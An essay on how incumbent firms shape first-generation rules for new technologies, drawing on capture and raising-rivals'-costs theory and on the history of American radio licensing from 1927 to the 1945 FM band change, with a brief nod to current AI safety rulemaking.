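# How established firms shape the first rules for a new technology: American broadcasting from the 1920s to the 1950s, and AI today

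## How established firms can shape a first set of rules

Governments usually write the first binding rules for a new technology while its uses are still unsettled and a few firms have already invested in it. Those firms employ the engineers who understand the equipment, can pay for lawyers and lobbyists, and have more at stake than almost anyone else. American broadcasting is a long-running example of what can follow. From the 1920s to the 1950s, federal officials decided who could transmit, on which frequencies and at what power, while networks, manufacturers and station owners lobbied for their own plans. The 1945 order that moved FM radio to a new band has become the standard example of a rule said to have protected an established industry. AI now raises the same suspicion. Since 2023, legislators and officials in the United States and Europe have been drafting the first safety rules for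 the most capable AI models, and the companies that build those models have commented extensively on the drafts.

An incumbent is a firm whose existing market position would lose value if new rivals or a new technology succeeded. First-generation rules are the earliest binding or near-binding rules that governments make for a technology, before its uses and market settle. They include voluntary codes that no serious firm could ignore. Regulatory capture, a term AI policy researchers borrowed from studies of railways and airlines, means regulation that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's influence. A rule entrenches an incumbent when it makes the incumbent's position harder to challenge, whether or not anyone intended that. Much of the disagreement over particular rules arises because people present evidence of entrenchment as evidence of capture.

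### Why early rules last

Regulators of a new technology face a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980, known as the Collingridge dilemma. They can intervene easily in the early years but cannot tell what the technology will do, and by the time they can tell, it is entrenched and hard to change (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*).

Rules harden through ordinary and mostly innocent decisions. Once a rule fixes a technical standard, manufacturers tool their factories for it and customers buy equipment that may work with nothing else. A licence becomes an asset that a bank will lend against. Contracts and court decisions come to depend on the rule, so anyone who proposes to change it ten years later is asking many people to write off money they spent in good faith. Procedure also makes change harder. In *Law Proofing the Future*,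 the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) uses "ossification" for what happens when hearings, analyses and lawsuits make rewriting a rule so slow and risky that an agency leaves it alone. Dickinson would rather leave new technologies to the general law of contract, fraud and injury, and so has reason to emphasise this problem, but people who favour regulation complain of it too.

Once a rule exists, some groups will also defend it. Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, an essay he published in 1983 while executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, observed that a regulation is the product of a hard-won political bargain, and that those who worked for it will resist reform. The economist Kip Viscusi thought the federal limits on cotton dust were an example. Large firms that had met the limits stopped asking for changes, presumably because the capital cost of compliance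 now made it harder for newcomers to enter. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, considered this inference hasty. A rule may survive because the two chambers, the filibuster and the presidential veto make any change of policy difficult in the American system, or simply because the public likes the rule.

Protective rules also do not last forever. Yandle's best example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Microwave, satellite and computer technology outgrew the wired network that the rules protected, and the company eventually saw more profit in the fields the rules barred it from entering than in its protected telephone business.

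### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. This reverses the usual picture, in which the public demands regulation and industry resists it.

Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can use that power in four ways. It can obtain money directly, as American airlines did through $1.5 billion in air-mail subsidies up to 1968. It can have the state keep out new firms. It can have the state hold back substitutes or encourage complements, which for butter producers would mean less margarine and more bread. Or it can have the state fix prices that competitors would otherwise undercut. Stigler expected industries to prefer control over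 entry to cash, because a subsidy open to any firm attracts new ones until nobody's share is worth much. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year, and the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

Stigler explained why consumers, who outnumber refiners, put up with a quota that raises the price of petrol. Citizens vote rarely and on everything at once, and the quota adds too little to the price for them to bother finding out about it. The firms that profit from it, however, will work hard to unseat a politician who opposes them. Parties need votes and resources, and an industry can provide some of both. Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries would do best, because a few large firms can more easily agree to share the cost of a campaign.

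He did not think firms got everything they asked for. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Hearings also cause delay and allow outsiders to take part.

One of Stigler's examples was the railways' response to trucks, then a new technology. Before about 1925 trucks seldom left the cities. As engines and roads improved, they began to take intercity freight from the railways, which fought back partly through state limits on truck weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Comparing states in the early 1930s, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where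 the average rail haul was longer (trucks threatened railways mainly on short trips) and where more of the roads had a good surface. The last result could equally reflect an honest concern for the roads, and it was statistically weak for six-wheel trucks. That concern is a less likely explanation for the station rule, because the damage a truck does to a road does not depend on how many stations it serves. Suspicion of influence is strongest when the details of a rule have no connection with its stated purpose and closely match an incumbent's interest.

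Stigler's general claim has held up less well than his examples. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. A retrospective essay in ProMarket, an online magazine on business and politics, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman later amended the theory. In his version, a regulator balances pressure from several groups, none of which has full control, and some of the results serve the public.

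### Gaining from a burden

A firm can also benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

The simplest way a rule can favour large firms is by imposing a cost that does not vary with firm size. Suppose a rule requires every maker of a product to run a testing and reporting programme that costs $10 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $1 billion, and 50% for a firm with $20 million. If each firm had been keeping a fifth of its revenue as profit, the large firm's profit would fall from $200 million to $190 million, while the small firm would go from a $4 million profit to a $6 million loss. Something similar seems to have happened under rules that few would call pointless. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, gives two of Peltzman's examples.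 New medicines must be proven safe and effective, and established drug companies can bear the cost of this far more easily than small innovators can. After the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, many smaller banks left the business.

At first, the rule in the example only makes the large firm $10 million poorer. A fixed cost does not change the cost of making one more unit, so a small firm that stays in the market has no reason to produce less or charge more. The large firm profits only if some rivals leave or never start, and it gets the business they would have had. A legislature can prevent this by exempting firms below a certain level of revenue, spending or computing power. Small firms sometimes have the political weight to get such treatment, as Stigler's oil refiners did.

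Costs that rise with output work differently, and Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the classic analysis deals with these. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modeled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Each small firm produces until its last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. If that cost rises, the fringe produces less, the market price goes up, and the dominant firm sells at the new price. Suppose the dominant firm sells 100 units, and a new standard adds 1 to its cost per unit but raises its rivals' costs by so much more that the price rises by 3. The dominant firm now makes 2 more on every unit, a gain of 200, even though the standard raised its own costs by 100. It can usually gain even more by adjusting its output.

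The general condition is that the price at which the leader can still sell its original quantity must rise by more than its average cost. How far the price rises depends on the market. In their model, for small changes,

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − m) × s)]

where *e* is the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up by one per cent), *s* is the corresponding elasticity of the rivals' supply, and *m* is the leader's market share. With half the market in the leader's hands, a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1, half of the rivals' extra cost passes into the price, so the rise of 3 in the example would need a rise of 6 in what rivals pay to make a unit. If buyers can switch freely to some other product, the price cannot rise at all, and the leader merely loses 100.

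Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible threat than a price war. The dominant firm need not lose money first, no rival has to go bankrupt, and a standard may be impossible to reverse once it is in place. A compulsory product standard might also shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an American mining case, in which an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machinery.

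Consumers lose if the rule only raises costs. They may gain, even at a higher price, if it also makes the product worth more to them, and the dispute over a safety rule is about whether it does. The arithmetic can show that an incumbent had a reason to want a rule, and later that it profited, but not whether the rule was worth having or who brought it about.

### Allies and information

Firms that want a rule because it would hurt their competitors do better when another group wants the same rule for respectable reasons, since few would get far by stating their own motive in public. Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists," after the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws out of conviction, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did their best business when legal sellers were closed.

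Yandle came to the idea after joining the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected industry to welcome an economist who wanted to get rid of the expensive ones, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. He also noticed that officials had their own reasons to prefer a simple rule that treats everyone alike, even where a more flexible rule would achieve the same end for less money. The simple rule leaves less room for mistakes, is easier to enforce and annoys fewer legislators.

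Sixteen years later Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, added that the two groups disagree over details. Bootleggers wanted to limit legal Sunday sales but not Sunday drinking. His favourite example was the American clean-air legislation of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, costly equipment for cleaning its exhaust, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups approved, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner western coal. He listed several clues to such alliances: rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt existing businesses. These clues are not proof, because refitting an old plant usually costs more than building a new one properly, and a regulator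 who was not trying to help incumbents might therefore write the same clause. The Baptists may also be right about a rule that bootleggers support.

Firms can also influence rules through the technical record that officials rely on. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how this happens in American rulemaking, with pollution rules as the main example. The law requires an agency to consider everything submitted on a proposed rule, however long, numerous or obscure the submissions. Agencies may not cap their length, as appeal courts do with briefs, so parties have every reason to send too much. As letters, studies, meetings and petitions pile up, groups with little money can no longer afford to read the file, and they drop out. The staff are left with a lopsided record and with threats of litigation that come mostly from one side. The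 final rule can then favour the party that stayed, even if the staff don't give way on every point.

Wagner holds that the process works even on officials who are determined to resist it, and that it can happen even when the dominant firms are not trying to manipulate anyone. A firm can also do it on purpose, by choosing terms and levels of detail that only its own specialists can follow.

Dickinson gives the example of California's consumer privacy act, which the legislature passed hurriedly in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot measure funded by a property developer. Legislators relied on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders, and the large technology companies worked to shape the bill rather than kill it. According to the state's own impact assessment, small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson, a critic of such laws, still grants that the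 act meaningfully expanded users' rights and that no one need have acted in bad faith.

### What counts as proof

All these accounts make it easy to suspect capture but give little guidance on how to establish it. Stigler worked backwards from results, writing in a later note that the "truly intended effects" of a policy "should be deduced from the actual effects". The problem, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, is that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is almost certain to succeed.

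Carpenter and Moss proposed a stricter standard. They define capture as the consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should describe the public interest specifically enough that evidence or argument could show the description to be mistaken. The accuser should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and prove that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

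In practice, it is hard to say what the public interest was. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking to statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well for judging an agency that drifts from its instructions, but less well for first-generation rules, where incumbents may be accused of shaping the statute itself or there may not yet be a statute. In those cases, one has to rely on the purpose officials announced and what disinterested experts advised at the time.

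Many allegations fail when they have to show causation. Suppose the billion-dollar firm in the first example testifies in favour of the $10 million programme, the legislature adopts it, and half the small firms close. The firm supported the rule and gained from it, but its engineers may have believed the product was dangerous. The firm may already have been running such a programme, so the rule cost it nothing, or it may have feared a harsher bill. The legislature might also have passed the same text whatever the firm said. Telling these explanations apart requires other evidence, such as drafts from before and after the firm's submissions, letters that give its reasons, cheaper alternatives that officials turned down, and provisions that burden rivals without reducing any danger.

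Yandle's example of the northern spotted owl shows how a firm can profit greatly from a rule without clearly having shaped it. In the early 1990s, court decisions and agency rulings closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the bird. Timber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land, and it reported first-quarter earnings 81% higher than a year earlier. The company had employed biologists to look for owls on land it didn't own, which suggests it may have contributed to the closures, but Yandle offers no evidence that their work led a court or an agency to close any land.

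An agency can favour large firms even without pressure from them. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled a regulator that approves new drugs, learns about them as it waits, and responds to political pressure. In the model, a pattern that looks like protection for big producers can arise even though no producer has captured the agency.

Even candid documents have to be read with care. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railway regulator. He wrote that the commission would come round to "the business and railroad view of things", and advised using it instead. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records the prediction of one man with a stake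 in the matter, and does not show that the commission did what he expected. The closest they found to a complete demonstration of capture was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they thought proof that the airlines had caused the policy was elusive.

Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new regime, and weak when industry influence has reduced a rule's benefits without eliminating them. The California privacy act would be a case of weak capture at most. They also describe corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. One tool for this is pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking regulators ruled that state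 mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. An incumbent can therefore capture policy by keeping rules weak as well as by making them burdensome, so evidence that a company fought a regulation does not rule out capture.

Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that such a high bar will miss some real cases, because firms seldom write down that they mean to work against the public. It is also hard to reconcile with Wagner's findings. If a rule favours the only party that had the means to argue about it, and that party never meant any harm, then by their definition no capture has taken place, even though rivals and the public are just as badly off. The effect is still entrenchment, and researchers can trace it in the number of firms that enter and leave, in prices, and in which products never reach the market, without evidence of what the firms intended.

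## Radio licences: the Act of 1927 and the reallocation of 1928

A radio station sends out a steady wave, its carrier, and loads voices and music onto it. Two stations on the same frequency never match exactly, and a receiver that picks up both carriers turns the difference into a whistle. Orestes Caldwell, one of the first American radio commissioners, explained this in a 1927 speech to engineers, which the Federal Radio Commission (1928) reprinted in its annual report. If one station on the 900-kilocycle channel is off by 250 cycles per second, listeners between it and another station on that channel hear a note near middle C. Caldwell estimated that people could hear a 500-watt station at 100 to 200 miles, but that its carrier could cause whistles up to 1,000 miles away. More power does not solve this, because it also enlarges the area where each station interferes with the other.

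Someone therefore has to decide who uses each channel. Stations can agree among themselves, a court can protect whoever came first, users can buy and sell the right to use it, or a government can issue licences. Americans tried all of these in the 1920s before Congress chose federal licences in 1927.

### The companies with the most at stake

In 1919 the US Navy did not want a British-controlled company, Marconi, to dominate long-distance radio, so it encouraged General Electric (GE) to buy Marconi's American subsidiary and put the business into a new American firm, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Admiral William Bullard, who had urged GE to make the deal, became the first chairman of the Federal Radio Commission in 1927.

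No single company owned all the patents needed to build a good transmitter or receiver. Between 1919 and 1921 GE, RCA, Westinghouse and the telephone company AT&T licensed their radio patents to one another and divided up the business. GE and Westinghouse would make receivers, RCA would sell them, and AT&T would make transmitters for sale. This patent pool gave its members power over everyone else who wanted to build radio equipment. The members soon quarrelled over broadcasting, which none had foreseen when they drew up the agreements. AT&T left broadcasting in 1926 and sold its New York station to RCA, which formed the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) with GE and Westinghouse as minority owners. The Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), a rival from outside the group, went on the air in 1927.

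A network, then called a "chain", sent one programme over telephone lines to many stations at once. It owned only a few of them. The rest were affiliates, independently owned stations that carried its programmes under contract. Advertisers valued a network by how many people its affiliates could reach, so NBC and CBS had a direct interest in which stations got the best frequencies and the most power.

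The Justice Department sued the members of the pool in 1930, alleging an illegal combination. Under the settlement of November 1932, GE and Westinghouse had to give up their shares in RCA, and the patent licences between the companies became non-exclusive. RCA kept NBC, its factories and many patents that other manufacturers still had to license. The settlement did not reopen the decisions about frequencies made four years earlier.

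### Before the Radio Act

Congress wrote its first general radio law in 1912, with ships and wireless telegraphs in mind. The law required anyone who transmitted to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Regular broadcasting began in 1920, and more than 600 stations were on the air by the end of 1923, according to the American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946). Many belonged to newspapers, department stores and electrical companies, which used them for publicity.

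Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, called four national radio conferences between 1922 and 1925 and used their recommendations to sort stations by power and move them to different wavelengths. The law gave him little authority to do this, and in 1923 a federal court held that he could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant. When the wavelengths filled up in 1925, his department stopped issuing new broadcasting licences anyway. A newcomer then had to buy an existing station, and officials usually approved the transfer. This favoured applicants with money. In Chicago, the *Tribune* could buy a station, while the Chicago Federation of Labor, a body of trade unions, could not.

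Towns meanwhile passed their own rules. In *Regulation before Regulation*, Kirkpatrick (2011) describes Atchison, Kansas, where residents had fixed some 300 aerials to the town's electric poles and the commissioners made it unlawful to "unnecessarily and electrically" disturb the atmosphere. Chicago appointed a municipal radio commission in 1924. Early in 1927 Minneapolis ordered stations to move their towers out of the city, with more powerful stations required to move further, and forbade local stations to broadcast at the same time.

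At the 1925 conference Hoover proposed a compromise in which Washington would set broad policy and regional boards would decide who got the licences in their area. Corporate broadcasters objected that politics would ruin the system. Owen Young, the chairman of GE, told Hoover that "there is no such thing as a region in broadcasting". Kirkpatrick thinks that federal regulation later looked inevitable partly because its supporters had suppressed this alternative. Even the regional plan left the assignment of channels to Washington, because a town could deal with a faulty sign or a noisy X-ray machine but could not stop a station two states away from whistling over its own.

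In 1926 the Commerce Department lost control of which wavelengths stations used. Zenith had moved its Chicago station to a wavelength the department had not given it, and in April a federal court held that Hoover had no power to stop it. Hoover did not appeal. In July the Attorney General agreed that the 1912 Act did not let the department assign wavelengths, hours or power. Nearly 200 new stations opened over the next seven months, and existing ones changed frequency as they liked.

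In November an Illinois state court found another remedy. The *Tribune*'s station, WGN, sued the Oak Leaves station for moving too close to its frequency. The judge ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away because WGN had been there first and had built up an audience. Under this rule a broadcaster could acquire a frequency by using it, much as a settler acquired unoccupied land.

To prevent that, Congress passed a joint resolution on 8 December requiring every licensee to waive any claim to a wavelength based on past use. The Radio Act of 23 February 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission of five members, one for each of five zones of the country, and required it to grant a licence when "public interest, convenience, or necessity" would be served. The Act did not define that phrase. It also forbade censorship, barred companies from combining radio and wire systems to reduce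 competition, and limited foreign ownership of a station's shares to a fifth.

### What the commission did in 1928

The new commission had 90 channels after setting six aside for Canada, and on 1 July 1927 it had 698 licensed stations on them. After hearings in its first weeks, it decided against widening the broadcast band, which ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, to make more room. It said that other services already crowded the neighbouring frequencies. Many receivers that people already owned also could not have picked up new stations in a wider band.

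In March 1928 Congress added the Davis Amendment to the Act, requiring equal numbers of licences, channels, hours and watts in each zone. Ewin Davis of Tennessee, who wrote it, feared that stations in the Northeast would dominate the South. The western zone got the same share as the others, although it had about 11 million people, compared with 27 or 28 million in each of the other zones, and nearly fourteen times the area of the north-eastern zone. The commission decided to redistribute every frequency at once. Ira Robinson, by then its chairman, thought the amendment called only for gradual change and voted against the plan.

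The commission first tried to reduce the number of stations. In General Order 32, issued in May, it told 164 of them, 91 in the crowded Middle West, to show why they deserved a renewal. The burden of proof was on the stations. Eighty-one escaped any penalty and 62 lost their licences: 26 after the commission considered their cases, four by surrender and 32 by default. The commission did not say why so many defaulted, but the hearings were in Washington in July, and a lawyer and a train journey were a serious expense for a 50-watt station. Whatever the commission intended, the procedure helped to entrench established stations.

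General Order 40, issued on 30 August 1928, divided the channels into classes. (Allocation means reserving frequencies for a service or, as here, for a class of station, while assignment means giving a particular station the right to use a channel.) Engineers based the plan on conditions at night, when signals carry furthest.

| Class of channel | Channels | Usual power | Stations at once, nationwide |
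|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | 5,000 watts and above | 40 |
| Regional | 35 | 500–1,000 watts | 90 |
| Limited service | 9 | 1,000 or 5,000 watts | 35 |
| Local | 6 | 10–100 watts | 150 |
| Total | 90 | | 315 |

A clear channel was one on which only a single high-powered station broadcast at night, so that farmers hundreds of miles away could listen without the whistle of interference. The forty stations in the top row had 44% of the channels. The 150 stations at the bottom shared six channels, about 25 to each, and listeners could hear them only close to the transmitter. Since the commission licensed 616 stations for 315 places, many also had to share broadcasting hours with a competitor.

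The commission did not close stations on a large scale. The number of stations fell from 732 when it began work to 616 under the new plan, and the Federal Radio Commission (1933) reported 599 in June 1933. But the commission did change how much each licence was worth. A station on a clear channel could reach several states and sell advertising on that basis, while one on a shared local channel might have a few evening hours and a range of a few miles.

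The idea of clear channels came from engineers as well as the networks. The experts who testified on how many stations the country could hold were a government physicist, a consulting engineer and a professor at the University of Minnesota. Engineers at the commission's April conference had asked for 50 clear channels, ten more than the commission created. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the main trade body, and two associations of radio dealers and manufacturers had proposed a much milder reallocation that would change existing stations as little as the law allowed.

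But the engineering left open which stations should get the clear channels. The commission's chief engineer, J. H. Dellinger, wrote that the commission could change its choice of stations within a locality at any time without harming the plan. The commission said it chose stations for their record, popularity and equipment. In a statement on the public interest that August, it said some channels should go to stations "so equipped and financed" that they could serve a very large territory. These criteria did not mention networks, but they described the kind of station that a network wanted as an affiliate. By one count, 21 of the 24 clear-channel stations that the commission created were network affiliates. That count evidently does not cover all forty channels, so it is better evidence that the allocation favoured affiliates than of their exact share.

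The commission denied ever preferring a station because of a network connection, and wrote that stations often joined a network only after getting a good assignment. Its example was WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin. The commission temporarily raised WEBC's power from 250 to 1,000 watts so that President Coolidge would have good reception at his summer home, and the station soon signed with a network. Even if every case went this way, the effect on competition was much the same, because the networks could wait for the commission to pick the strongest stations and then sign them up.

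The commission did try to limit the networks directly. The magazine Radio Broadcast expected that under the new plan chain programmes would "no longer crowd the few choice dial positions". General Order 43, of September 1928, forbade clear-channel stations within 300 miles of each other from carrying the same programme for more than one hour between seven and midnight. According to the texts in Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928), the commission postponed the order five times and repealed it in December 1929, before it had taken effect, to assure the "uninterrupted broadcasting of high-class chain programs". It blamed a "storm of protest" from listeners. Many listeners probably did want the programmes, and the networks certainly wanted to keep supplying them. The federal government did not adopt limits on the networks until 1941.

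People also moved between the commission and the industry. Henry Bellows, one of the original commissioners, had managed a Minneapolis station and later became a vice-president of CBS. Sam Pickard, who helped draw up the 1928 assignments, left in 1929 to become a vice-president of CBS. Louis Caldwell represented the *Chicago Tribune* at a commission hearing in January 1928 and several stations at another in April, then became the commission's general counsel in June. That autumn the *Tribune*'s station, WGN, received one of the Middle West's eight clear channels. The commission therefore heard the industry's view from its own members and staff. These moves don't show that any particular assignment was a favour, and few people outside the industry knew much about radio law in 1928.

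### The decline of non-profit stations

Colleges, churches and unions ran many of the early stations. The Benton Institute's *From AM radio to satellite TV* reports, from an essay by a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that only 4.3% of stations in 1926 were "commercial broadcasters". By 1934 non-profit stations had about 2% of air time. The 1926 figure exaggerates the change, because it cannot include all the stations that shops, newspapers and manufacturers ran to advertise themselves, and these were hardly non-profit. The historian Robert McChesney's counts are a better guide. He found more than 200 non-profit stations in 1927 and about 65 in 1934, most of them weak.

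McChesney treats this as a political defeat. Bunk's *Before Net Neutrality, There Was Radio Regulation*, a summary of his argument, says that the commission met executives and engineers from NBC and CBS in unpublicised sessions before it settled its plan. In a 1929 report the commission said that profit-seeking stations gave the best "general public service" because they had to offer what listeners wanted. It called stations with a particular message "propaganda" stations, and these included most non-profit stations.

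That distinction had practical consequences. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, describe how the commission scrutinised WCFL, which the Chicago Federation of Labor had by then managed to put on the air, and WEVD, the Socialist Party's station in New York. Both survived with help from prominent supporters. Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher whose broadcasts had helped drive a district attorney and a city prosecutor from office, lost his licence over what he said on the air. Samples and Matzko oppose public-interest rules for the internet, and their cases show the standard at its worst, but the labour and Socialist stations were not frauds or nuisances. The trade association, the NAB, did not welcome every use of this power. Its managing director proposed supporting Shuler in the Supreme Court, arguing that the decision gave radio less protection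 than newspapers.

Most non-profit stations lost their place less dramatically. The commission could cut a college's hours or power, move it to a crowded channel, or ask it to share time with a commercial station that wanted the rest. It also announced that a broadcaster without adequate equipment to hold its frequency was not entitled to a licence. Like the testing programme in the earlier example, this equipment cost about the same however many listeners a station had. The new standards may have pushed some colleges out, though historians have not established how many.

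The commission cannot have caused the whole decline, however. McChesney's own figures show that the number of college stations fell from 128 in 1925 to 95 in 1927, when the commission had barely begun work. Colleges had to pay for their stations from their own budgets, and some had already lost interest. The number then fell more steeply, to less than half of the 1927 figure by 1930.

In 1934 Congress replaced the Federal Radio Commission with the FCC, and defenders of non-profit radio tried to use the bill to win back some of the airwaves. John Harney, a Catholic priest whose order ran a New York station with very limited hours, drafted a proposal that Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield introduced as an amendment. It would have cancelled all existing licences within 90 days and reserved a quarter of broadcasting facilities for educational, religious, labour, farm and similar non-profit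 groups.

The amendment would have taken frequencies from commercial stations, and the NAB campaigned hard against it, with Bellows, the former commissioner, leading its legislative work. The Senate rejected it by 42 votes to 23. That was the result the industry wanted, but opponents also had an argument that did not depend on its interests. The amendment allowed the new stations to sell advertising to cover their costs, so listeners might have got more commercial stations under religious or educational names. Congress instead told the FCC to study the idea. The FCC held hearings that autumn and advised in 1935 against any fixed quota, saying that existing stations could give educators time.

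### Why Congress did not sell the frequencies

For a generation, judges and historians explained the 1927 Act by saying that there were not enough frequencies for everyone, so the government had to choose who got them. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that almost everything of value is scarce. One cannot grow wheat and park cars on the same piece of land at the same time, yet no federal commission decides who gets land. People who want it more can buy it from its owners. Coase argued that the government could have defined rights in frequencies and sold them, and he blamed muddled thinking for its failure to do so.

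Coase was right that interference alone does not require licensing, since the Oak Leaves judge had dealt with it by an ordinary injunction. But his historical explanation is wrong, because lawmakers knew about property rights in frequencies and deliberately rejected them, as the economist Thomas Hazlett showed in 1990. *Abolish the FCC* (Hazlett, 2024) quotes Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act, as saying that its aim from the beginning was to prevent "private ownership of wave lengths".

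Hazlett thinks that politicians and established broadcasters made a bargain. Congress gained power over a medium that could make or ruin careers. The broadcasters accepted vague public duties, and in return the commission kept newcomers out. He holds that first-come rights had already given radio several years of orderly growth, and that Hoover let the confusion of 1926 happen to force Congress to act. His book *The Political Spectrum* (2017) extends the argument to later technologies.

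Hazlett argues that the large stations gave up the chance to own their frequencies outright because the Oak Leaves rule would also have let anyone claim unused frequencies, and licensing prevented that. The commission's refusal to widen the band fits this explanation well, but it also suited firms with no interest in keeping stations out. The historian Richard John (2025) notes that makers of receivers wanted regulation too, because it made broadcasters less likely to move to wavelengths their sets could not receive. RCA had an interest both in keeping stations out and in keeping broadcasters on wavelengths its sets could receive.

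Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Congress knew what it was rejecting, but argue that it did so because it feared a few companies would buy up the frequencies and decide what Americans could hear. Hoover told a House committee in 1924 that there must be "no monopoly over the distribution of material". A spokesman for independent stations warned of a company that would allow only one kind of religion, one kind of politics and one kind of soap on the air. In January 1926 Senator James Couzens asked whether someone could take over the whole Chicago district by buying its stations, since the department let a licence pass to whoever bought the equipment. He said he did not want to create a "franchise value" in the privilege of broadcasting. Newspapers did not raise the same problem, because a rival could always start another one.

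Couzens spoke ten months before the Oak Leaves decision, so that case did not create the opposition to private ownership, though it probably made Congress act faster. Moss and Fein also point to the limit on foreign ownership, which station owners were unlikely to want because it reduced the number of possible buyers for their stations. They compare licences to votes, and note that a free market in votes would end any shortage in the economist's sense but defeat the purpose of having votes.

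Moss and Fein recognise that public speeches are weak evidence of private motives, and they allow that broadcasters' self-interest may have played a part. But Hazlett's evidence that both sides gained from the law does not show that they struck a bargain, and independent stations supported federal control alongside the large ones. In 1927 every station already on the air stood to gain from limits on new ones. The interests of large and small stations diverged only in 1928, when the commission began to rank them.

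For that reason, evidence about the Act cannot settle the argument about the reallocation. Moss and Fein explain why Congress kept the frequencies in public hands, but they explain much less well why a commission created out of fear of monopoly gave its best channels to stations that fed two networks. They suggest that the commissioners may have thought bland commercial broadcasters were unlikely to tyrannise anyone, and they concede that federal policy favoured such broadcasters from the start. The historian Allison Perlman gave a similar explanation in a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting* (2026). She said the commission believed that stations seeking large audiences served the public best, and that unions, educators and immigrant groups served narrow audiences.

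McChesney's account fits the reallocation best, because it deals with who received what and who had access to the commissioners. It is weaker on whether that access caused the outcome. The networks met the commission in private and benefited greatly from the plan, but no known draft or letter shows that they dictated it, and independent engineers supported clear channels. By the strict test of Carpenter and Moss, the evidence for capture in 1928 is strong on motive and result but does not fully prove that the industry's actions changed the outcome.

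Selling the frequencies might not have helped the stations McChesney cares about. The market in licences before 1927 had already favoured the *Tribune* over the unions, and in an open auction colleges and churches would have had to bid against RCA. Reserving a share of channels for such stations, as Wagner and Hatfield proposed, would have protected them whether the government sold the frequencies or assigned them.

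## FM radio and the change of band in 1945

The AM band that the radio commission divided up in 1928 had fewer than a hundred channels, and established stations held the best ones. In the 1930s engineers learned to use frequencies about forty times higher, where almost nobody yet had a station to protect. Frequency modulation (FM) was suited to these frequencies, and in 1940 its inventor, Edwin Howard Armstrong, predicted that it would replace AM within five years. In June 1945 the FCC moved FM from the band at 42 to 50 megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second) to one about twice as high. Almost every FM set in American homes then needed an adapter to keep receiving FM stations. According to the popular story, RCA arranged the move to protect its AM network and its investment in television.

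### How FM keeps out noise

An AM (amplitude modulation) station carries sound by varying the strength of its wave. Lightning and electric motors also change the strength of the wave that reaches the receiver, and an AM receiver plays those changes as static along with the programme. An FM station keeps the strength of its wave constant and varies the frequency. An FM receiver can therefore remove most of the static by trimming every peak of the wave to the same height before it turns the changes in frequency into sound.

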